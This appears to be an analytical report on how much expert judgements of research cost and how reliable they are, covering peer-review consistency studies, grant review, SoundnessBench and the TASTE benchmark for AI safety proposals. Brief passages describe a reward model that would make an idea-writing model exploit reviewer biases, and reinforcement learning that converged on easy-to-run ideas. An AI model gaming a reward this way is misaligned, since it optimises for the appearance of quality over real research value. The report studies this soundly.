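People reviewing a proposal often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" but that the paper would deserve acceptance if the experiments succeeded. Once the ideas had been carried out, almost every reviewer took the results into account. One AI idea, for example, did little better than prompting the model to show empathy.

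Experiments also exposed problems that reviewers had missed in the proposals, such as weak baselines and high computing costs. One AI proposal called for a dataset that doesn't exist. Another had impressed the idea reviewers by planning to have native speakers rate a model's answers. The person who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human ratings. Six AI ideas and no human ideas had a planned human evaluation replaced in this way, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

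The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because running an experiment doesn't make an idea less new. The later reviewers could count papers published up to December 2024 as earlier work, but that applied equally to the human ideas, whose novelty scores hardly changed. Disappointing results may have lowered reviewers' opinion of the rest of the project, including its novelty. If so, the scores given after execution are biased too.

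### Fifty times the price

The two studies allow a direct comparison of costs. Judging one idea from its proposal cost

2.3 reviews × $25 ≈ $57.

Judging it by its outcome cost, before computing expenses,

103 hours × $20 + $600 + 4.2 reviews × $50 ≈ $2,870.

The outcome label was therefore about 50 times as expensive. That ratio understates the difference in labor, because the people who carried out the ideas earned only about $26 an hour including the bonus, well below what the reviewers earned. The outcome label took about 88 times as many hours (107 against 1.2), and it would have cost about 88 times as much if everyone had earned the same hourly rate. All 43 projects together cost about $123,000, enough to pay for more than 4,900 reviews of proposals.

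Only 7% of the $2,870 went to reviewers, so most of the expense lies in doing the research. Judging long pieces of finished work is cheaper than producing them, but it is still slow. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, experts from 44 occupations compared unlabelled work by humans and AI systems. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. A comparison took over an hour, and an expert's first grading of a given task took 109 minutes, worth $86 at median wages. Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. These rates count a tie against a win as half an agreement, so guessing at random among win, tie and loss would score about 56%. The 70.8% is therefore less impressive than it would be if the experts had always had to pick a winner.

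### What a cheap label can miss

The idea reviewers shared a tendency to overrate AI ideas, and collecting more reviews would not have corrected it. A buyer who spent the $123,000 on thousands more proposal reviews would probably have become very confident that the AI ideas were better.

A reward model trained on proposal reviews could make this worse. If it were used to train a model that writes research ideas, that model would score higher for whatever reviewers overrate, such as an ambitious plan that is too expensive to carry out. Carrying out the projects would reveal the problem, but only after about a hundred hours of work on each.

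Proposal scores also ranked ideas from the same source poorly. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. Under the same bell-curve conversion used for the intraclass correlation, the project with the higher proposal score would be the better of two about 55% of the time for human ideas and about 47% of the time for AI ideas.

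These correlations come from only 19 and 24 ideas, so either could easily be wrong by 0.2. Noise in the reviews also pulls them toward zero. Suppose 30% of the variation in proposal scores and 50% of the variation in outcome scores reflected real differences between ideas. Even if an idea's real promise perfectly determined its real outcome, the observed correlation would be only √(0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.39. Experts may therefore still be able to foresee results, but the data give little reason to use two or three proposal reviews to decide which ideas to carry out.

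Asking experts which idea will work better doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed 25 NLP experts pairs of ideas from published papers and asked which had performed better on benchmarks. Each expert earned $50 for an average of nine pairs and spent 9.1 minutes on each pair. The team kept 222 of 225 answers, so a usable answer cost $1,250 ÷ 222 ≈ $5.63, about a ninth of what it costs to have one reviewer assess two full proposals.

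Five experts judged each pair, and their majority vote was right on only 48.9% of the 45 pairs. With so few pairs, their true accuracy could be 60% or so, but it is unlikely to be high and may be no better than chance. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random. That chance rate is above 50% because each expert's own vote counts toward the majority.

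Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up related papers. It was right on 64.4% of the same 45 pairs and scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas that NLP researchers had carried out for Si's project. Its training labels came from results other researchers had already paid to obtain.

### Later work on AI ideas

Published results can supply many more such labels. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs of ideas collected from public leaderboards. A small model trained on them picked the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. These labels are cheap because the experiments are already done, but they record only which method scored higher on a benchmark.

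AI systems can now also do much of the work that took Si's participants 103 hours. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that writes the code for an idea, runs it and returns a score. On one of two tasks, more than 90% of the ideas from two Claude models ran successfully. When models used the scores to guide their search for new ideas, they raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best result from students on a Stanford course. On the other task, they cut the training time of a small language model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the human record was 2.1 minutes. Using the scores as a reward in reinforcement learning improved the average idea but not the best one, because the model converged on a few simple ideas that were easy to run.

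The lead that AI ideas had in the 2024 reviews has not held up against a tougher human standard. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six language models the literature up to the end of 2025 and compared their proposals with papers researchers published in 2026. In blinded expert review, the AI proposals scored below the human papers. The gap was smallest on presentation and largest on expected success. This fits the execution study, in which AI ideas looked better as proposals than they did once carried out. But published papers are harder to match than the human ideas in the 2024 reviews, which were written in ten days for $300, and the models included small, fast ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

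AI has done much better where it could test its ideas and measure the results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, paid 28 experienced safety researchers $150 an hour, for up to eight hours each, to propose ways of reducing failures such as deception in small models. The team tested the resulting 30 ideas against methods from AI agents that cost about $4 an hour to run. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the human ideas addressed. The contest was uneven, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and each AI figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison was possible only because public benchmarks exist for these failures. Chen and colleagues name two safety problems that are much harder to score: supervising systems more capable than their supervisors,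 and finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal.

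## Peer review: how far experts in one field agree

Conferences, journals and funders already collect far more expert judgements of research than an AI developer could easily buy. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) counts 134,912 public reviews from 2017 to 2025 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. By comparison, Si and colleagues paid for 298 reviews in their study of research ideas. Most peer reviewers are unpaid, so their scores could be a cheap source of research-quality labels. How useful those labels are depends on how often a second group of reviewers would agree with the first.

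### Two committees for the same papers

The organisers of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, have tested this twice. In 2014 they picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees. They assigned reviewers to the committees at random, but divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and recommend decisions, by hand so that both committees covered the same fields. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the process.

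| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees reached different decisions on 43 papers, or 25.9%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the reviewers did not know that a second committee existed. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, but only 99 were accepted by both. So if the conference reviewed the papers again, about half of the accepted papers would be rejected, and about 15% of the rejected papers would be accepted.

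Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35.1% of them. The real committees disagreed about a third less often, which is a kappa of 0.34. The same calculation for 2014 gives 0.31. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since then, so this growth does not seem to have made reviewing less consistent.

Many of the differing decisions were close calls. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might move up or down a grade, and if these near misses count as agreement, the committees differed on only 16.0% of papers. The organisers later showed area chairs and their supervisors what the other committee had written. Of those who replied, 48% said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement, 45% stood by their own committee's decision, and 7% thought the other committee was right. But in some cases one committee had found an incorrect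 proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions.

Some of the gap may come from the authors, who received both sets of reviews and in 50 cases replied only to the committee that had given the higher scores.

The two committees agreed least about the best papers. NeurIPS chooses a few of its accepted papers for talks or special mention, and the committees picked 29 and 25, with only 3 in common. If the conference had accepted only papers chosen this way, a second committee would have rejected 89% of them. Breadth of interest also affects the choice of talks, which may explain part of the disagreement. Still, the result is a bad sign for reward models, because once a model in training writes mostly competent proposals, the comparisons that matter are between good ones, where experts seem to agree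 least.

### Estimates for later conferences

According to Huang, nobody has directly measured how often two committees disagree about the same paper since 2021. Huang estimated the rate for ICLR by fitting a statistical model to the public scores. The model separates differences between papers from differences between reviewers of the same paper, and Huang used it to simulate two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend over nine years. Using four reviewers instead of two reduced the rate of disagreement by 5 to 8 percentage points.

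These estimates are probably a little low. Huang checked the method against NeurIPS 2021, leaving out withdrawn papers. The real committees differed on 26.6% of the remaining papers, but simulated committees of four differed on only 21.9%. Adding some randomness to the final decision raised the simulated figure to 25.7%. The public scores also date from after reviewers have seen each other's opinions, which hides some of their initial disagreement.

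### How much one reviewer's score is worth

An accept-or-reject decision combines the opinions of several people, whereas a buyer of labels usually pays for one opinion at a time. Cortes and Lawrence estimated what a single score contains by fitting a simple model to about 6,000 scores:

score = quality of the paper + harshness of the reviewer + reviewer's personal opinion of the paper.

The three parts had variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Excluding differences in reviewers' harshness, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

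That estimate looks optimistic. The Spearman–Brown formula says that if one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.5 and three reviewers, two committees' average scores should have a correlation of 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, which implies that r is about 0.29. The estimate may be too high because reviewers on the same committee influence each other, and the model includes any resulting agreement in its measure of quality. In 2021 the correlation was 0.59. With four reviewers per committee, the usual number that year, Huang calculates a reliability of about 0.26 for one reviewer.

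Under the bell-curve conversion, two reviewers with a reliability of 0.26 put a random pair of papers in the same order 58% of the time. Kappa is then 0.17, and it takes

1 / 0.17 ≈ 6 comparisons

to match one error-free label. Each comparison needs two reviews, one for each paper, so this comes to 12 reviews.

A whole committee is more reliable than a single reviewer but uses more reviews. A correlation of 0.59 converts to an agreement rate of 70% and a kappa of 0.40, so 2.5 committee comparisons match one error-free label. Each comparison takes eight reviews, four for each paper, so matching one error-free label takes 20 reviews. For training, spreading single reviewers over many pairs is therefore again the more efficient use of reviews.

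### Journals and grants

The average reliability of 0.34 that Bornmann and colleagues found for journals is probably too high. They combined 70 reliability figures from 48 studies, and the larger studies reported lower agreement. The expected reliability fell from 0.40 for a study of 100 manuscripts to 0.34 for a study of 500, probably because small studies are easier to publish when they find good agreement. Studies that did not describe their rating scale also reported higher reliability. Giving large studies more weight lowers the average to 0.23. The studies that used kappa averaged 0.17.

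Agreement between reviewers did not differ detectably by discipline or decade. Hiding the authors' names also made no detectable difference, though only three of the figures came from reviews that did this.

*Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) examined 23,414 reviews of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. A single review had a reliability of 0.26. Proposals received 2.8 reviews on average, and the mean of that many reviews had a reliability of 0.50. The research area affected reliability most. The applicant's age and gender had no detectable effect on it, and the size of the grant had hardly any.

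Other funders have similar figures. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, found reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.29 for single reviews at four Norwegian funders. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application. A survey of the evidence, *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, cites 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences, 0.19 for the sciences and about 0.23 for medical research.

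The table applies the bell-curve conversion to some of these figures.

| Reviews | Reliability of one review | Agreement rate | Labels needed to match one error-free label | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals, average of studies | 0.34 | 61% | 4.5 | Bornmann and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 0.26 | 58% | 6.0 | Huang |
| Austrian grants, humanities | 0.32 | 60% | 4.8 | Mutz and colleagues |
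| Austrian grants, natural sciences | 0.26 | 58% | 6.1 | Mutz and colleagues |
| Austrian grants, medicine | 0.23 | 57% | 6.8 | Mutz and colleagues |
| Austrian grants, social sciences | 0.21 | 57% | 7.3 | Mutz and colleagues |
| Austrian grants, biosciences | 0.18 | 56% | 8.5 | Mutz and colleagues |
| Norwegian grants, range over four funders | 0.18–0.29 | 56–59% | 5.3–8.7 | Hesselberg and colleagues |

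The 56% agreement in the paid study of research ideas is at the bottom of this range, so those reviewers were not unusually unreliable.

The ranking of disciplines is uncertain. In Norway, reviewers disagreed most in the humanities and least in mathematics and the natural sciences, almost the reverse of the Austrian ranking. The Norwegian study, by Hesselberg and colleagues, measured how many points reviewers' scores lay from an application's average, whereas the Austrian figures are intraclass correlations, which also rise when the proposals themselves differ more. Humanities proposals in Austria varied more than twice as much in quality as those in the natural sciences, judging by their scores. This gave the humanities a higher correlation even though individual humanities reviewers differed by more points.

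Agreement rates depend on the items being reviewed as well as on the reviewers. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes that several earlier studies with low reliability had covered only a narrow range of applications, such as the top 18%. Reliability was higher over the full range. Pairing excellent proposals with terrible ones can raise the agreement rate in a set of comparisons, but a reward model learns little from pairs it could already order correctly.

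### Do specialists agree more with each other?

Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers whom a funder had picked for their knowledge of an application's topic disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers. The team had expected reviewers from the same narrow specialty to agree more than reviewers from different ones. Specialists may notice more problems, and may differ over how much each one matters. But the funders did not assign reviewers at random, and they may have sent the most complicated applications to specialists.

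Reviewers agreed much more closely in an Australian trial. The organisers chose a few highly expert readers for each subdiscipline and paid them a small sum to read every proposal in it. Bornmann and colleagues report that the average of about four readers' ratings of the research team had a reliability of 0.88. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that implies about 0.63 for one reader, compared with roughly 0.2 in ordinary Australian reviewing. Some of the gain may have come from rating the team, since it is probably easier to agree about a team's record than about the promise of a project. The trial also changed several things at once: its readers were more expert than usual, they were paid, and they could compare each proposal with all the others in the subdiscipline.

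That last change is the easiest for a buyer of labels to copy, and it is worth copying because the same average score can lead to different decisions in different topics. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, a study of 50,289 ICLR papers on 219 topics. Among papers from 2026 that scored about 5, acceptance rates in two topics typically differed by 6 percentage points. Some communities may score more strictly, or area chairs may know something that the scores do not reflect. Either way, someone who turns ICLR scores into pairwise comparisons should pair papers on the same topic, because otherwise some labels may record only which community scores more generously.

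None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give the same papers to two panels, one from a single specialty and one from several. They also don't report agreement rates for subfields of machine learning such as interpretability or AI safety, so the best available guide is the figure of about 0.26 for NeurIPS as a whole.

### Why more reviewers may not help

Averaging cancels out reviewers' independent errors but not the ones they share.

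Suppose two groups of reviewers both have a reliability of 0.3. In one group, reviewers agree only because they can all partly see how good a paper is. In the other, a third of the variance they share comes from a common bias, such as a preference for polished writing. The table shows how often the average score puts a random pair of papers in the right order.

| Reviewers per paper | Right order, no shared bias | Right order, with shared bias |
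|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 65% |
| 4 | 79% | 72% |
| 16 | 88% | 78% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

The bias hardly matters with one reviewer per paper, because personal opinions cause most of the errors, but it matters a great deal with sixteen. Both groups would show exactly the same agreement between reviewers, so a buyer could not use a study of agreement to tell which group they had hired. The estimate of six comparisons per error-free label is therefore a best case.

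Cortes and Lawrence argue that some inconsistency can be useful because, without it, every committee might reject the same kind of good paper. AI reviewers may lack that protection. *APRES* (2026), which describes a system for revising and evaluating papers, found that committees of AI models were more consistent than human ones, particularly when the models came from the same family. Related models probably share many mistakes, so their consistency is weak evidence that they judge well.

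### What the unpaid work is worth

In 2021, more than 8,000 unpaid reviewers wrote roughly 34,000 reviews for NeurIPS, about 3.9 for each of the 8,765 papers that reached review. Reviews of the finished projects in the study by Si and colleagues took just under an hour and cost $50 each. At those rates, the NeurIPS reviews would have taken about 30,000 hours and cost $1.7 million.

The true value is probably higher, because conference papers are longer than many of those projects and reviewers also have to answer authors and talk to each other. If each review is assumed to take three hours, and experts earn Mercor's average of about $95 an hour, the total would be 102,000 hours, worth $9.7 million. The experiment added about 3,400 reviews, worth $170,000 to $970,000 on the same assumptions. That may be one reason organisers have run it only twice.

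Twelve reviews match one error-free comparison of papers, which would cost $600 at $50 a review. In the study of research ideas, the equivalent cost was about $410, with a wide margin of error. Finished papers may be easier to judge than proposals, but they take longer to read.

The Australian readers and Si's participants were all paid, but neither project compared paid reviewers with unpaid ones doing the same job, so the results can't show whether paying peer reviewers makes them more accurate.

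### SoundnessBench: keeping only the clear cases

A developer with this many free reviews can discard most of them. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SoundnessBench* to test whether AI models can recognise a badly designed study before anyone runs it. ICLR reviewers give a separate score for soundness, meaning whether a paper's methods support its conclusions. Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 submissions from 2022 to 2026 and processed them in several steps.

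The team kept a paper only if its reviewers were fairly confident (at least 3 out of 5 on average) and had given similar soundness scores. They labelled a paper "high" if its average soundness score was 3 or more and "low" if it was 2 or less, and dropped the rest. An AI model then extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments from each paper, leaving out the results. Another step split each extract into separate claims and checked them against the paper, and the team discarded any extract if the paper supported less than 70% of its claims.

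This left 1,099 proposals (641 high and 458 low), about 3% of the submissions. At 3.9 reviews per paper, each usable label took about 125 reviews to produce. Ho and colleagues got the reviews for free, but at $50 a review, each label would have cost more than $6,000, so filtering this heavily is impractical for anyone who has to pay for reviews.

They then had twelve AI models judge the proposals. On average, the models rated 74.0% of the low-soundness proposals as sound. At that false-positive rate, a developer who used a typical model as a filter would run about three-quarters of the badly designed studies. The models also rated 91.8% of the high-soundness proposals as sound, so they approved most proposals of both kinds.

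Telling the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong reduced their false-positive rate to 19.9%, but they then approved only 36.2% of the good proposals. The average of their success rates on good and bad proposals was 59% with the ordinary instructions and 58% with the strict ones, where guessing gives 50%, so the strict instructions led to more rejections without making the models better at telling good proposals from bad. GPT-5.4 did best with the ordinary instructions, averaging about 70%, but rejected every proposal under the strict ones. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than all twelve tested and may do better.

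The models could spot gross errors. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 good proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It had difficulty with subtler flaws.

ICLR reviewers had seen the results and the models had not, so Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. Measured against these verdicts, the models' false-positive rate was 64.8%, almost the same as the 65.3% measured against the ICLR labels for the same proposals. The reviewers' access to results therefore does not fully explain the models' high false-positive rate.

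The published rates imply that the researchers agreed with the ICLR labels on about 260 of the 327 proposals, or 80%. That is a kappa of roughly 0.53, far higher than for two ordinary reviewers. The researchers rejected about 50 of the 119 proposals that ICLR reviewers had rated highly, but approved only about 17 of the 208 that ICLR reviewers had rated poorly. Good results may have led the ICLR reviewers to overrate some weak plans, or the researchers may have been stricter. It's hard to tell which, because only one researcher judged each proposal.

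Filtering by agreement also removes the borderline papers, which caused about half of the differing decisions that NeurIPS area chairs explained. It probably removes many unusual papers too, because some experts admire them and others dismiss them. A reward model would then be trained on few close cases, where a developer most needs an expert's opinion. The filter would also keep a paper that all its reviewers overrated for the same reason.

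## Ten safety researchers and 92 usable comparisons: the TASTE benchmark

Ho and colleagues built SoundnessBench from reviews that ICLR had already collected. AI safety has no such archive of scored proposals, so Baig and colleagues had to hire researchers and collect every judgement themselves. Their benchmark, TASTE, has 92 comparisons for testing whether AI models can judge safety research. It took about 90 hours of expert time to produce, largely because the researchers' first opinions agreed little more often than they would have by chance.

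### How the researchers scored the proposals

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, wrote the proposals. Baig and colleagues started with 93 human-written proposals from the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. They used the model to infer a question that might have led to each one, and added some questions of their own. The model then drafted 80 proposals per question, and several rounds of mostly automatic selection reduced the 80 to three. The final set had 45 questions and 135 proposals of about 280 words each.

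The ten raters came from MATS, a fellowship for AI safety researchers, and Constellation, a research centre. They had between six months and four years of experience in the field. Four of them rated the proposals for each question, working alone at first. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (as good as an idea from a full-time safety researcher), and rated their confidence on that question as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two teams of two. Teammates discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, but did not have to agree.

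A researcher who scored one proposal above another expressed a preference. The instructions encouraged ties, because a few firm preferences were more useful to the project than many forced ones. Working alone, the researchers expressed 370 of 540 possible preferences between proposals for the same question.

Baig and colleagues checked a preference against the other team's scores. Teammates influence each other, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that a label was reliable.

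### Agreement before and after discussion

The table shows how often the other team agreed when the proposals were written for the same question. The number in brackets is how many comparisons each rate is based on, excluding ties.

| Researcher's confidence | Working alone | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
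| Any | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

Overall agreement fell from 53% to 49% after discussion, a change small enough to be chance. But discussion did make the researchers' confidence more informative. The agreement rate for strong-confidence preferences was about 7 percentage points higher than for the rest before discussion, and about 24 points higher afterwards. Hearing a colleague's objections may have helped the researchers recognise which of their opinions were well founded.

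The rise from 59% to 68% for strong-confidence preferences is uncertain, because with so few comparisons it is only about the size of its standard error. One researcher also supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons and had an agreement rate of 62% on them, compared with 59% for all the preferences they had expressed alone. The other six researchers who reported strong confidence after discussion had an agreement rate of 75% on the remaining 28.

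Averaging two people's scores would take less effort than arranging a conversation. Baig and colleagues tried this by averaging the scores behind strong-confidence preferences with the teammate's scores from before the discussion. Agreement was 57% over 44 comparisons, no better than the 59% without averaging. This suggests that talking adds something. A teammate can point out that a researcher has misread a proposal, whereas averaging only halves the mistake's effect on the score. But the difference between 57% with averaging and 68% after discussion could be chance.

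### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, for example about how widely a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
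| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading, confusing text and gaps in knowledge account for 32% of the disagreements. A conversation can resolve many of these, because one person can point the other to a sentence or a paper.

Disagreements that come from different expectations are harder to settle. One researcher is probably closer to the truth, but finding out which may require running the experiment. When researchers weigh criteria differently, there may be no right answer. In one discussion, a researcher preferred the simplest proposal as a sensible first step, a teammate thought it lacked novelty, and they agreed to disagree.

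Baig and colleagues recommend giving future raters proposals closer to their own specialties, which should reduce the disagreements caused by raters not knowing earlier work. It might not raise agreement overall, since Hesselberg and colleagues found that grant reviewers chosen for their knowledge of a topic disagreed more than other reviewers.

Some of the low agreement is probably due to the proposals being similar in quality. An AI system had already removed the drafts it rated weakest, and nearly three-quarters of all scores were 2 or 3. Raters tend to agree less when they see only a narrow range of quality, as with grant applications.

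### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

Keeping only strong-confidence preferences after discussion leaves 65 comparisons between proposals for the same question. To get more, Baig and colleagues also used the overall scores to compare proposals written for different questions. A researcher who is confident about ten questions has scored 30 proposals, which give 30 comparisons within questions and up to 405 across them.

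The next filter keeps only preferences where the researcher's two scores differ by at least two points. The table shows its effect on strong-confidence preferences after discussion, with the number of preferences in brackets.

| Proposals compared | Scores differ by 1 or more | Scores differ by 2 or more |
|---|---|---|
| For the same question | 68% (65) | 83% (19) |
| For different questions | 64% (914) | 79% (147) |

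A large gap between scores was a much poorer guide before discussion. When researchers working alone reported strong confidence and scored two proposals at least two points apart, others agreed with them on only 46% of 26 comparisons within questions and 59% of 270 comparisons across questions. A buyer who collected confident, emphatic opinions without discussion might therefore have gained little.

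The two filters leave 166 pairs, but four proposals appear in many of them, and one of them appears in 40. Baig and colleagues therefore limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left the final 92. Of these, 18 compare proposals for the same question and 74 compare proposals for different questions.

Often no single held-out rater had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues sometimes compared one rater's score for the first proposal with another's for the second. Agreement with the final labels, measured this way, was 77% over 85 pairs, and the other seven pairs were ties. Mixing a harsh rater with a generous one adds noise, so this method probably underestimates agreement a little. A single held-out rater had scored both proposals in 50 of the 92 pairs, and they report 83% agreement on those.

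The 77% figure may also be too high. Baig and colleagues justified the filters with the same data they used to measure agreement. Excluding every pair that contains one of the four most frequent proposals leaves 52 pairs and reduces agreement to about 70%. Agreement was much lower on an additional batch of 24 questions, although only four of the ten researchers took part and the proposals came from a slightly different process.

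One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another supplied 27, while four of the ten researchers supplied none. A model that does well on TASTE has therefore mostly learned to predict two researchers' preferences, which their colleagues share about three-quarters of the time.

### About an hour for each usable pair

Baig and colleagues say only that they paid professional rates, but the length of the sessions allows a rough estimate of the cost. For every five questions, a researcher spent 90 minutes working alone and 60 minutes in discussion. That is 30 minutes per question, so the whole project took

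45 questions × 4 researchers × 30 minutes = 90 hours.

This comes to 59 minutes for each of the 92 usable pairs. At an assumed $100 an hour, close to Mercor's average pay, the labels would have cost $9,000, or about $98 per pair. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid experienced safety researchers, each pair would have cost $147. Neither figure includes an agency's margin or the time spent recruiting the researchers and preparing the proposals.

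The price also makes the data look like better value than it is, because the 92 pairs reuse only 50 proposals. If a researcher misjudged one proposal, the mistake could affect as many as ten labels. Ninety-two pairs with no proposals in common would contain more information, but they would need 184 proposals, more than the project had.

At the same yield, 1,000 usable pairs would take about 980 hours. The ten researchers gave an average of nine hours each, so they would have to give 98 hours each, or the project would need about a hundred more similarly qualified researchers.

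### Many weak labels or a few good ones

An agreement rate of 68% corresponds to a kappa of 0.36, and 53% corresponds to 0.06. By the noise rule, each strong-confidence label after discussion therefore carries about six times as much information as a label from a researcher working alone. But far fewer of them survive, and the two effects almost cancel:

370 labels × 0.06 ≈ 22 error-free labels

65 labels × 0.36 ≈ 23 error-free labels.

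The costs are less equal, because the second set also needed the discussions.

| | Working alone, any confidence | After discussion, strong confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 370 | 65 |
| Expert hours | 54 | 90 |
| Cost at $100 an hour | $5,400 | $9,000 |
| Equivalent error-free labels | 22 | 23 |
| Cost per error-free label | $243 | $385 |

Based on these figures, a developer training a reward model should keep all the weak labels. The 36 hours of discussion would be better spent having four researchers rate each of 30 more questions.

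But this advice is uncertain because the agreement rates are imprecise. Even if every comparison were independent, the true agreement rate of researchers working alone could be anywhere from 48% to 58%, so their 370 labels could be worth anywhere from 0 to 62 error-free ones. The 65 labels made after discussion could be worth between 8 and 39. A developer who can't afford to waste the whole budget therefore has a reason to pay for discussion.

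The strong-confidence labels may also come from easier pairs. If two equally reliable raters agree on 53% of pairs, each is right about 62% of the time. Such a rater would match even perfect labels only 62% of the time, but the held-out raters matched the strong-confidence labels 68% of the time. Unless this was luck, the held-out raters must have found these pairs easier too, and easy pairs are less useful for training a reward model.

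The case for filtering is much stronger for a test, because the labels serve as the answer key. A perfect judge would agree with labels from researchers working alone only about 62% of the time. A model that scored 58% might then be excellent or mediocre, depending on small errors in the estimate of how noisy the labels are. If the 77% agreement also comes from equally reliable raters, about 87% of the labels in the final set are right, so a perfect judge would score about 87%. That leaves much more room between guessing and perfect judgement, and makes it more worthwhile to study a model's individual mistakes. Baig and colleagues mainly propose TASTE as a test for methods of training research judgement. Safety researchers can get the discarded scores on request, so someone could still try training on them.

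### Is ten minutes per proposal enough?

The 90 hours spread over 540 ratings average ten minutes per proposal, with six minutes of solo work and four of discussion. That may be too little time for anyone to judge even a short research plan. Misreading caused 17% of the disagreements, which suggests that some raters read too quickly.

In a related experiment without a discussion or confidence ratings, Baig and colleagues asked researchers to compare longer proposals of about 500 words, some written by people. Agreement was around 50%, and the team similarly concluded that the reviewers would have needed more time as well as a discussion.

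Extra time alone may not help much, though. In the study by Si and colleagues, reviewers spent 32 minutes on each proposal, and their agreement rate was only 56%, even on ideas from the top and bottom quarters. Those proposals were longer and from another field, so the comparison is only approximate.

Whether more time is worth paying for also depends on how good the labels already are. Doubling the time researchers spend working alone would be worthwhile if it raised their agreement from 53% to 56%, because kappa would double from 0.06 to 0.12. Doubling the time for the whole process would be harder to justify, because agreement on strong-confidence labels would have to rise from 68% to 86% if the same number of labels survived.

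The objection is a good reason to try longer readings, and it also limits what the 77% figure means. The figure shows that hurried experts often share an opinion when one of them is confident after a discussion, but not that they would hold the same opinion after a day's thought or after seeing the results of the research. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two proposals written by an earlier AI system in the selection round for the Fellows Program, without telling the judges. One came last out of 74 and the other came 37th, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them. The team believes that researchers who spend up to 30 minutes per proposal can find the best AI proposals comparable to human ones. It sees this partly as a sign that the AI system can produce good proposals and partly as a limitation of quick reviews.

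### Whether models can replace the raters

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026. Each model read the researchers' instructions and predicted which of two proposals a particular researcher had scored higher. Claude Fable 5 did best with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%.

With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best score would have had about an even chance of reaching 60%. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, which is some evidence that it did better than guessing. If the labels are right 87% of the time, a model that scores 60% picks the better proposal about 64% of the time.

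A reward model has to score each proposal separately, which is harder than comparing two side by side. When Baig and colleagues tested models this way, Fable 5 reached 58%.

Changing the instructions sometimes helped. Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% when asked to give its own opinion instead of predicting a researcher's. Kimi K3 reached 66% after seeing the researchers' scores and comments on other questions. Some of these gains are probably due to luck, since the team tried many combinations of models and instructions on the same few pairs. The models' explanations suggest that they used the examples crudely, for instance by noting which techniques a researcher tended to like.

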